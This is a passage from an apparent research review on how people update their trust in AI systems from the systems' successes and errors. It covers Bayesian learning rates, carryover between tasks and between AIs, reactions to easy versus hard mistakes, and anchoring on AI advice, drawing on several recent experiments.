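| Only the reports that moved | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

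Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the last line as nearly perfect learning, because it excludes reports that didn't move. Suppose, for example, that Bayes' rule gives a 15-point drop after each of four failures, and a person's private belief drops by 0, 3, 12 and 15 points. The average drop is 7.5 points, so this person learns at half the Bayesian rate. But if they move the slider only for changes of at least 10 points, only the drops of 12 and 15 are counted, and these average 13.5 points, or 90% of the Bayesian step. Someone who ignored two of the failures and responded fully to the other two would produce almost the same data.

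People tended to change their reports when they had most reason to. An unchanged report adds nothing to the fitted line, so the reports that changed must account for roughly 52% of the variation in the Bayesian steps (0.494/0.949, the ratio of the two slopes), although they are only a third of all reports. A large gap between what someone expected and what the AI did also strongly predicted whether the report changed.

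People's beliefs about an AI may change even when their reports don't, because many Bayesian updates are tiny. Someone who is 90% sure of an AI, with a strength of 10, should gain less than one point from another right answer, and few people would bother to record that. Others may answer only in multiples of ten. Biswas and colleagues tested 18 models of how reports change. One that combined rounding with too little weight on the evidence predicted that 67.2% of reports would stay the same, while ordinary Bayesian updating predicted 4.9%. In the data they used for this comparison, 66.7% stayed the same. But a model with a one-off shift after the first answer predicted a similar share, 64.7%, so the share of unchanged reports is not enough to establish that rounding was the cause.

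Simple rounding also doesn't easily explain the low slope. Suppose a belief rises by two points per answer and the person rounds it to the nearest ten. The report then moves by ten points about once every five answers, so the average change is still two. This kind of rounding leaves most reports unchanged without making people look slow overall. Among the reports that do move, it would also raise the slope far above 1. However, a person who moves the slider only after their belief has changed a lot would look slow, especially in a task of only ten questions.

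Fatigue is another possible explanation, since participants answered the same questions about the AI thirty times. They changed about 37% of their reports after each of the first three answers in a task, and between 29% and 33% after later ones. The decline is small, and some would occur without fatigue because Bayesian updates get smaller as evidence builds up.

The best evidence that leaving estimates unchanged mattered comes from people who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all thirty trials. At the start of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, close to the 30.5 for everyone else, and the AI surprised them about as much. By the end, their average error was still 29.5 points, while everyone else's had fallen to 21.1. They may have privately known better by then without reporting it. Whether people changed their estimates also had little to do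 with the traits the researchers measured, such as AI literacy or enjoyment of hard thinking.

### Could the benchmark create the shortfall?

The slope depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, which they answer imprecisely. Random error in those answers would lower the slope even if everyone learned perfectly.

Suppose everyone's true strength is 4, so each person moves one fifth of the way from their belief towards the outcome after the first answer. Their replies to the hypothetical questions should then be 20 points apart, but half of them give replies 30 points apart and the other half give replies 10 points apart. Although the average gap is correct, people with the 30-point gap appear to under-react and those with the 10-point gap appear to over-react. The first group counts for more in the fitted line because its benchmark steps are larger, so the slope is 0.8 instead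 of 1.

Noise alone could bring the slope down to 0.5 only if the replies were much noisier, for example if four people in five gave replies 10 points apart and the fifth gave replies 60 points apart. Nobody has reported how consistently people answer these questions, which would require asking them twice. The slope was slightly higher under the strictest rule than under the lenient one, as expected if noise lowers it, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The check with different assumed strengths doesn't settle whether noise is responsible either. People without usable replies receive fairly small benchmark steps, so they have little influence on the line whatever number the researchers assume.

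Replies could also be wrong in the same direction. People asked back to back what they would think after a success and after a failure may feel that the two numbers should differ, and exaggerate the difference. They would then seem to learn slowly only because their views changed less than they had predicted.

The errors at the end of each task provide a rough check that doesn't use the hypothetical replies. Suppose a person's first guess has strength *n*, meaning they treat it as worth *n* observations. If they then see ten answers and the share that are correct matches the AI's true accuracy, Bayes' rule leaves them with *n*/(*n* + 10) of their initial error. With a strength of 4, an error of 30.5 points should shrink to about 9. Participants who moved at least once ended with an error of 21.1 points, which under Bayes' rule implies a strength of about 22. That would be a lot of confidence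 in a guess about an AI they had never seen attempt the task, though they may have had it. Some slowness in learning or reporting therefore seems real, even if the figure of one half is uncertain.

### Advice from an AI of unknown reliability

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues concerns learning about the AI, but a single piece of advice is also evidence about the question it answers. If an AI says that a person in a photograph is over 21, someone who thought the person was 17 might conclude that the person is older than they look, or that the AI is bad at judging ages. An ideal reasoner would shift a little towards both conclusions.

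Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, mainly studied the first kind of learning. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, in this case the AI.) They showed 377 participants 160 faces each. For each face, participants used a slider to estimate how likely the person was to be over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. Participants never found out whether the AI was right. The researchers analysed 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the verdict.

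Participants left their belief unchanged 78.6% of the time. Accurate beliefs improved their chances of winning a $6 bonus, so a lack of payment can't be the reason. Most of the unchanged beliefs already agreed with the AI, but its advice should still have made people somewhat more confident, unless they thought it was based only on information they already had.

To summarise the changes, Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights. In its simplest form, it is

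odds after advice = (strength of the advice)^*a* × (odds before advice)^*c*

where both weights, *a* and *c*, equal 1 for a perfect reasoner. The full version adds a general lean towards one of the two answers. The estimates were 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the person's own belief. When the AI said "over 21", the advice should have multiplied the odds by 2.75, taking someone from 50% to 73%. With a weight of 0.51, and ignoring the lean, that person reaches only 63%. The closeness of 0.51 to the slope of 0.52 in the other experiment is a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things on different scales.

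The average also hides a pattern. The next table compares what people did after the AI said "over 21" with what Bayes' rule would recommend if the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs.

| Belief before the advice | Actual change | Change under Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost sure the person was under 21 (average 2.5%) | +29 points | About +4 points |
| Slightly inclined to think so (40% to 50%) | +8 points | About +24 points |

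The same people therefore adjusted far too little when they were unsure and far too much when the AI contradicted an answer they said they were nearly certain of. The large adjustment may still have been wise. People's first judgements were right only 61.8% of the time, so many of their near-certain answers must have been overconfident, and a contradiction was a good reason to reconsider. Overall, people still gave the AI too little weight. Their accuracy rose to 66.2% after the advice, while the AI alone was right on 76.3% of the faces.

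The adjustable rule fitted the data worse than a simple rule of thumb because it predicts the smallest changes when people are most certain. Under the rule of thumb, people keep their belief if it agrees with the AI and otherwise move it part of the way to 50%. Kovach and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in data from radiologists who received probabilities from an AI, so the pattern is probably not confined to online workers guessing ages.

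There is little sign of the second kind of learning, which is learning about the AI. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was 76% accurate overall, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people 21 or younger. This group's beliefs changed in much the same way as those of the group that wasn't told. At the end, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average and the other group put it at 67%. Participants also gave the AI's advice about the same weight late in the experiment as early on.

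This is weak evidence of slow learning, because participants got no feedback and so had little to learn from. Their only sign of a bad AI was its disagreement with a judgement they were sure of. Kovach and colleagues looked at what people did with the next piece of advice after the AI had contradicted a nearly certain judgement and they had barely changed it. There was a hint that people took less notice of the advice after one such apparent error, but the effect almost vanished once the researchers allowed for other factors.

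### Slow learners who quit early

If people learn slowly from an AI's record, they should be slow to abandon the AI when it fails. In the earlier example, one failure lowers the ideal user's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, below their own accuracy of 0.65. The same failure lowers a half-rate learner's estimate only to 0.675, which is still above it.

Slow learning also prolongs mistakes in both directions, and how long they last depends on what "half-rate" means. One kind of slow learner counts each answer as half an answer and eventually reaches the truth, but later. Another always moves half as far from the first belief as a Bayesian would, and so never gets more than halfway to the truth. The table compares these two kinds of learning for a believer, who starts at 90% with a strength of 10, and a sceptic, who starts at 40% with a strength of 4. Both people are right 65%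 of the time alone and see all the AI's answers.

| Type of learner | Wrong answers in a row before the believer stops delegating | Right answers in a row before the sceptic starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 4 | 3 |
| Counts each answer as half | 8 | 6 |
| Moves half the Bayesian step | 13 | 21 |

Ten questions per task are too few to show which kind of slow learner is more common. Biswas and colleagues included both kinds among their 18 models, and each best described fewer than 5% of the sequences of reports.

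Slow learning can therefore explain why people stay too long with a bad AI and why they are slow to return to a good one, but not why they would leave after one error. In discussing their first paper, Biswas and colleagues describe a user who sees a model make something up once and still distrusts it after many correct answers. Slow learning explains why the distrust lasts, but a slow learner would not have lost much trust after a single error.

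One possible solution to the puzzle is that some users learn fully from a failure and others don't learn from it at all. If a failure leaves half of all users at 0.75 and takes the other half to 0.60, the average is 0.675, the same as if everybody learned at half speed, but the half at 0.60 quit. The reanalysis partly supports this reading, since most reports did not change and the rest changed a lot. Among the reports that changed, the difference between seeing a wrong answer and seeing a right one was about 19 points, close to the 20 points expected from an ideal user with a strength of 4. This would explain how a population can appear to learn slowly on average and still lose users after a single error. It would not mean that anyone over-reacts, because the users who quit are the ones who learned properly. However, no one has shown that the people whose reports drop after a failure are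 the ones who then stop delegating.

People may also give failures more weight than successes. In the reanalysis, a model with separate learning rates for successes and failures best described 26% of the sequences, behind only a model with no change (36%). People were also less likely to change their reports after a right answer than after a wrong one, even allowing for how surprising the answer was. Both results are tentative, because the method correctly identified only 40% of simulated people who had separate learning rates, and people who already rate an AI highly have little room to rate it higher. Li and Steyvers also found unequal learning rates, but failures counted for more in one condition and successes in another.

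The low average slope limits how strongly people can be reacting to failures. Take people who correctly believe that an AI is right 75% of the time. For them, the Bayesian step after a failure is three times as large as the step after a success, and the fitted slope works out as

slope = 0.75 × reaction to failures + 0.25 × reaction to successes

with each reaction expressed as a share of the Bayesian step. If the slope is 0.5 and people ignore successes completely, their reaction to failures is two-thirds of the Bayesian step. It could be larger only if successes lowered their opinion. So in this case, people on average under-react even to failures.

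People who respond too weakly to every answer could still end up thinking too badly of the AI. Suppose someone makes 60% of the Bayesian change in belief after a failure and 20% after a success, which gives a slope of 0.5. The AI gets one answer wrong, then three right, then one wrong. An ideal user's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.60, returns to 0.75 and ends at 0.67, above the 0.65 needed to delegate. The uneven learner's belief falls to 0.66, recovers only to 0.69 and ends at 0.64, so this person gives up on a good AI, but only after the second error.

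A third possibility is that people react too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler argued this in a 2025 paper that Kovach and colleagues cite. They suggest that people know which way to revise a belief but are unsure how far, so their revisions vary less than they should with the strength of the evidence. Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism shrinks as evidence gets weaker, which fits this explanation.

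If the same is true with AI, whether people react too little or too much to an error would depend on how long they have used the system. Suppose someone always moves one-tenth of the way from their current belief towards the latest outcome. A failure takes this person from 0.75 to 0.675 whatever came before. If the belief had a strength of 4, an ideal user would have dropped to 0.60, so the person has reacted half as much as they should. If it had a strength of 40, an ideal user would have dropped only to 0.73, so the same reaction is about four times as large as it should be. After a second failure in a row, the person is at 0.61 and quits, while the ideal user with the longer record is still at 0.71.

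On this account, the two findings come from different situations. Biswas and colleagues watched people learn about an unfamiliar AI over ten questions, when each answer was strong evidence and people would be expected to under-react. People who have used an AI for months would instead over-react to one more error, which by then is weak evidence. This is an extrapolation, since Augenblick and colleagues did not study how people track an AI's record. The account also doesn't fit the face experiment well. The AI's advice there was about equally strong throughout, but whether people changed their judgments too much or too little depended on how sure they had been beforehand.

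Comparing people in the existing data who reported strong and weak starting beliefs would not be a fair test, because noise in their hypothetical replies would by itself produce the predicted pattern. People who understated how far their beliefs would move would seem to have strong starting beliefs and to over-react, and overstating it would have the opposite effect. A better experiment would give some people a record of 4 answers and others a record of 40, with the same share correct, and then show everyone the same error.

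## Do people carry a verdict on an AI from one task to another?

Someone who has used a chatbot to correct grammar may next ask it to plan a trip, and has to start with some belief about how well it will do. If they base that belief too heavily on how it handled the grammar, they overgeneralise, which is the second cause of poor reliance that Biswas and colleagues propose.

People could carry a verdict on an AI from one of its tasks to another, from easy questions to hard ones within a task, or to a different AI. Evidence for one kind of carryover isn't evidence for the others. For example, a person may take a chatbot's spelling mistake as a sign that it is bad at algebra without thinking less of another company's chatbot.

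### From grammar to travel planning

The three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues recorded 480 moves from one task to the next. When a person's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was about 3 points higher (0.296 per point, standard error 0.043). A simpler model that did not account for each person's general level of belief gave 4.3 points (0.432 per point).

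Once the model included the closing belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not significantly predict the opening belief (0.018, standard error 0.024). We would expect this if an AI's record affects people only through the beliefs they form from it. The record may still have had an effect, because when Biswas and colleagues left out the closing belief, an extra 10 points of accuracy on the previous task went with an opening belief 0.9 points higher (0.088 per point, standard error 0.023).

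By that estimate, the 60-point difference between the AI's accuracy on grammar and on pictures would change a person's opening belief on the next task by only about 5 points. In the researchers' model, a 5-point increase would raise a 50% chance of delegating to about 52%.

### Optimists or carryover?

Closing and opening beliefs would be correlated even if nobody carried anything over, because some people think better of AI in general than others do. Suppose Ann thinks well of AI and Ben does not. Ann ends the grammar task with a belief of 70 and starts the travel task at 75, while Ben ends at 40 and starts at 45. Ann's belief is higher than Ben's both times, even though neither of them used the grammar answers to judge the AI's travel planning.

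People with more general trust in automation had higher opening beliefs, by 8.4 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. Biswas and colleagues checked whether personal traits explained the carryover by controlling for AI literacy and enjoyment of hard thinking, and the carryover estimate stayed at 0.297. But they did not control for general trust, although it predicted opening beliefs more reliably than either of those traits.

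A stricter test in their appendix compares each person only with themselves. It checks whether people who ended a task with a higher belief than usual for them also began the next task with a higher belief. The carryover fell to 0.041 (standard error 0.050), which is indistinguishable from zero, so much of the original correlation may come from people like Ann and Ben.

However, this test probably makes carryover look too small. Suppose a person normally opens every task at 60. They close the first task at 60 but, for some passing reason, open the second at 80. Because their belief moves slowly, they close the second task at 70, then open the third at their usual 60. The higher closing belief was followed by the lower opening belief, so carryover looks negative when it is zero. With only two cases per person, this can distort the estimate a lot. The true figure is probably between 0.04 and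 0.30.

The order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence that there is some carryover. Participants were randomly assigned to do grammar or pictures just before travel, so optimism cannot explain why opening beliefs were higher after the more accurate task. The estimate of 0.9 points for every 10 points of accuracy probably understates how much people carried over from their first task. Those who did travel third had already done both grammar and pictures, so for them the comparison measures only the effect of which came last.

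### How much carryover would be right?

For Biswas and colleagues, a rational user would judge an AI afresh on each task. That is correct only if an AI's accuracy on one task does not help predict its accuracy on another.

Suppose half of all AIs are strong at grammar, answering 80% of questions correctly, and the other half are weak, answering 40% correctly. The same is true of travel planning. A new user expects 60% on each task. Then the AI gets a grammar question wrong. Weak AIs make errors three times as often as strong ones, so there is now only a 25% chance that this AI is strong at grammar, and the user should expect 50% on grammar, a drop of 10 points. How far the belief about travel should drop depends on how many AIs have the same strength on both tasks:

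| AIs equally strong or weak on both tasks | Chance this AI is strong at travel | Belief about travel | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no connection) | 50% | 60% | 0 points |
| 65% | 43% | 57% | 3 points |
| 75% | 38% | 55% | 5 points |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 10 points |

In the second row, the ideal user carries over 3 points out of 10, the same proportion as in the main result of Biswas and colleagues. If AIs vary as much in accuracy on one task as on the other, the right share to carry over equals the correlation between their strengths at the two tasks, which is 0.3 here.

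To find the right amount of carryover, researchers would have to test many AIs on both tasks and measure how well accuracy on one predicts accuracy on the other. The experiment could not measure this because it used a single scripted AI with three fixed levels of accuracy. Researchers would also need to know what participants could have known. A fair test by the standard of Hullman and colleagues might first show people how twenty other AIs had scored on grammar and travel, then measure how far their beliefs about a new AI carried over from one task to the other.

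A rough calculation makes it doubtful that people carried over too much. After ten answers on the first task, an ideal user whose belief has a strength of 4 would hold a closing belief about 7 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.3, she would carry 0.3 of that, or 2.1 points, over to the second task. Before the third task she has seen both of the others, and their order makes no difference to her, so the effect is zero. The average of the two cases is about 1.1 points for every 10 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 0.9 points that participants carried over. Participants therefore overgeneralised if the true correlation is near zero, but not if it is 0.3.

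People also have to generalise to some extent, because nobody can keep a separate record of an AI's accuracy on every kind of question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents an AI as having the answers at scattered points in a space of tasks and estimating the answers in the gaps between them. In this model, users know roughly how good the AI is overall but not where the gaps are, and they are slow to find them when tasks differ in many ways.

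An overall verdict can also be too favourable, because users run into an AI's gaps more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

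The best evidence that people generalise too much comes from *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which recorded what participants believed about their own abilities, other people's and an AI's. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. This is more clearly a mistake than the result of the three-task experiment, because these participants had evidence about the correlation itself. But someone who started with a reasonable expectation that abilities go together, and revised it too slowly, would give the same answers, so the mistake may not reflect a separate habit of thought.

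### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from a language model's answer to one question to how it would do on another. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

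For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. BERT predicted these changes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. It predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy would not affect beliefs about arithmetic.

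So people seem to generalise selectively, which is hard to reconcile with a single verdict on everything an AI does. The results of Biswas and colleagues may still be compatible with this, because ten answers are stronger evidence than one and may affect beliefs about less similar tasks. Many participants may also have changed their minds too little to change their estimates. According to *The Belief Update Gate*, the later reanalysis of the three-task experiment, most reports stayed the same even after an answer on the same task.

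BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs about another question more often than a right answer would (46% against 32%). When an AI is usually right, an error would change even an ideal user's beliefs more than a success would, so this difference is not necessarily a bias.

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse in use because of how people generalise. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable calculus. After trying the first model, a user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic, gives it only arithmetic questions and gets every answer right. After trying the second, the user concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equally many of each kind, a third of the answers are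 wrong.

They then tested whether this happens with real models. They used BERT to predict what people would believe about each model's answers, and scored those beliefs against the truth. A right answer scored the person's belief that it was right, and a wrong answer scored their doubt. To represent a cautious user, who relies on an AI only when at least 99% sure, they gave wrong answers 99 times as much weight as right ones. Higher scores are better:

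| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

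The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. The last column gives wrong answers nearly all the weight, so its scores mainly measure how much people doubt a model's errors. On average, people would give a wrong answer from either Alpaca or GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right. The scores are also averages, so making fewer errors does not improve a model's score. If Alpaca got 60 questions in 100 wrong and GPT-4 got 20 wrong, a cautious user would probably still be much safer with GPT-4, even if they doubted its errors slightly less. The calculus example shows that a better model could do worse in use, but these scores do not show that GPT-4 did.

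### Does an easy mistake count for more?

A chatbot that solves a hard equation but miscounts the letters in a word seems stranger than one that counts the letters correctly but fails the equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such reactions to "human projection", in which people assume that an AI has an overall level of ability, as a student does, and that what is hard for humans is hard for the AI. People therefore treat a failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability and a success on a hard question as strong evidence of high ability.

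To see why this follows, suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak AI gets 50% and 10% right.

| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Wrong on an easy question | 17% |
| Wrong on a hard question | 36% |
| Right on an easy question | 64% |
| Right on a hard question | 83% |

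This reasoning is sound if difficulty for humans predicts difficulty for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux tested people's beliefs in a case where human difficulty did not predict AI difficulty. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to adults and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly and did about as well on hard ones as on easy ones.

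In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance on ten questions each, and 222 others predicted how a randomly chosen person had done. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the predicted chance of a correct answer fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT, about half as much as for a person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest, so they expected too much of it on the easy questions and too little on the hard ones.

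Participants then learned how ChatGPT, or the person, had done on a different question and could revise one of their predictions. Their confidence in ChatGPT fell about 5 points more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, for the questions used. After a success, their confidence rose about 13 points more if the question was hard.

These beliefs were wrong about ChatGPT, but participants had no way of knowing that its accuracy was unrelated to difficulty. A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants more chance to learn. Participants chose 60 times whether a human or an AI should answer a question, and each time saw whether the one they had chosen was right. Humans answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. At the end, participants chose who should answer 10 more questions of each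 type. Giving the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 34% of people gave it all the work and 55% divided the work correctly. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% gave it all the work and 73% divided it correctly. This fits the idea that a human-like AI makes people expect a human-like pattern of strengths. But a human-like style may also make people trust the AI more, which would have the same effect here because the common mistake was to use it too much. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people. People who gave the AI all the work lost only about one right answer in 20, so they had little reason to look for a better way to divide it.

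Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, using a parenting chatbot called Dewey. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. One group saw answers that a reasonable person might have given after misunderstanding the question, and the other saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install it is useless, but closer to the point than one about baby food. The stranger answers lowered beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw them chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group.

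The parents' reaction may have left them worse off, because Dewey was usually accurate. It could still have been reasonable if a strange answer about baby food is a sign that a chatbot handles questions badly in general. One accurate chatbot isn't enough to tell. That would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make strange mistakes also make more mistakes overall.

### Why the kind of error may not matter

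In a preregistered experiment published in April 2026, Anthis and colleagues found that easy mistakes did not reliably reduce people's willingness to use an AI tool more than hard ones did. They showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether they could use it, so the best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

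People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25 cents. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.161), but the result is also consistent with a true difference of about 3 cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors.

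This result can be reconciled with Dreyfuss and Raux, because their participants revised a belief after seeing one answer, while participants in the diagram experiment saw ten. The number of errors was fixed, so anyone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. By Dreyfuss and Raux's reasoning, the failures should lower their opinion of the tool more than usual, and the successes should raise it more than usual.

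The invented example shows that the two effects can cancel out completely. Strong and weak AIs have the same 5% chance of getting the easy question wrong and the hard one right (0.1 × 0.5 for the strong AI, 0.5 × 0.1 for the weak one). They also have the same 45% chance of getting the easy question right and the hard one wrong. In both cases the person is back at 50%, where they started. This always happens in the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model of test scores. If everyone answers the same questions, the estimate of ability depends only on how many answers are right, not on which ones. People who reason as Dreyfuss and Raux propose could therefore make nearly the same bids in both groups.

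Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that people care about how clearly they can see what a tool can and cannot do, as well as whether its abilities match their expectations. People rely on a calculator, which is nothing like a human, because they know what it does. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams were about as easy to notice as failures on complex ones. Researchers could test this explanation against the idea that the effects cancel out by keeping the same errors but scattering them so that people cannot see a pattern.

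Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's opinion of how useful AI in general was to them more than errors on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036). So the kind of error may affect what people think of AI without changing what they will pay for a particular tool.

### From one AI to another

In 2010, David Keller and Stephen Rice studied whether trust carries over between machines by comparing two theories of how people trust several automated aids at once. Under component-specific trust theory, people judge each aid by its own record, whereas under system-wide trust theory, they treat the aids as one system and trust them as a whole. Participants in a simulated flight task had to keep a target on track while watching several gauges, each with its own aid. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much like an unreliable one, as system-wide trust theory predicts.

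This is stronger evidence of a mistake than carryover to an unfamiliar AI, because the participants could observe both aids at work. But tracking each aid separately takes attention, and the participants were busy with the flight task, so judging the aids together may have been a sensible way to save effort.

*Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, later compared carryover between AIs with carryover between people. Participants read about failures in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Those who read about an algorithm's failure expected another algorithm to fail more than those who read about a human official's failure expected another official to fail. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

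Biswas and colleagues describe two further studies with similar results. In *One Bad Apple* (2024), Benjamin Richardson and colleagues had people use several algorithms for prediction tasks, and found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues studied moral judgements in *The AI Double Standard* (2025). After seeing one AI behave harmfully, people thought worse of AIs in general, and they generalised more than they did after seeing a human do so.

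A stronger reaction to AIs than to humans may be justified. Two government offices may use the same software, and different chatbots may have been trained on much of the same text, so one AI's failure can be evidence about another, whereas two officials usually have less in common. As with tasks, the right amount of carryover depends on a correlation, here between the errors of different AIs. Moral judgements are even harder to assess because there is no accuracy score to compare them with.

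People don't always carry a failure over from one AI to another, either. Teddy, the salesman who switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck, blamed only ChatGPT. Someone who blamed AI in general would have had no reason to try DeepSeek and would not have found out that it could solve the problem. Carryover between AIs can keep people from discovering that an AI is good, even if they have never seen it make a mistake.

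## Do first answers and first impressions stick?

The third cause of poor reliance that Biswas and colleagues propose is anchoring on early impressions. The idea of anchoring goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, which Collins (2025) describes in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. People watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

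This is plainly an error because a wheel provides no information about the United Nations. But most starting values are informative. Collins gives the example of a buyer who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. Staying close to that price is a mistake only if the buyer gives it more weight than it deserves.

Research on AI advice uses the word "anchor" for at least three starting values, which lead to different predictions:

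| Anchor | What people would do if they stayed too close to it |
| --- | --- |
| The AI's answer | Agree with the AI too often, even when it is wrong |
| The person's own first estimate | Move too little towards good advice |
| An early impression of how good the AI is | Judge the AI differently depending on whether its successes or its failures came first |

Anchoring on the AI's answer causes over-reliance, while anchoring on one's own estimate causes under-reliance, so we need to know what people anchor on to predict which error they will make. Biswas and colleagues' proposal concerns only early impressions. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI*, apply the term to a message that told participants the best score they could achieve.

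### Staying close to the AI's answer

Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people may stop as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible. If so, giving them more time should help them reject an AI's wrong answers. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly study hours.

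The workers practised on 15 students and were shown the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases consistent with this. The workers then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction shown. For eight of these students, the researchers had replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one, so the AI was right only 58% of the time.

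Workers saw each student on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. On the eight altered cases, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers estimate that 15 extra seconds could have raised disagreement by between about 1.5 and 27 percentage points. The study also had no group that worked without the AI. More time probably improves anyone's judgement of a student, so the workers may have become better at the task whether or not the AI's answer had been biasing them.

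A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without the AI. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people had information it lacked. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. The last column of the table covers students for whom the AI was wrong with less than 75% confidence.

| Group | Seconds per student | Correct, all students | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
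| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time did little by itself here. Among people who had 25 seconds, those given a wrong, low-confidence AI prediction were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those given no prediction. Showing the AI's confidence helped somewhat, but everyone who saw it also got the extra time, so we can't separate the two effects.

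Rastogi and colleagues conclude that anchoring lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Collins objects that the participants had been told the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice. Anyone who uses such advice will do worse when it is wrong. They could avoid this entirely only by ignoring the AI, which would also lose them its help when it was right. The table fits his point, since overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, with gains on the AI's correct answers roughly offsetting losses on its errors.

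Suppose a person who is right 62% of the time disagrees with an AI on a pass-or-fail question, and their errors are unrelated. If the AI is right 85% of the time, as the researchers told participants, there is a 78% chance that it is right in this disagreement. If it is right 60% of the time, as it actually was, the chance is 48%. So participants who believed the researchers should have followed the AI on most disagreements, but if they had known its true accuracy, they should have followed it on slightly fewer than half.

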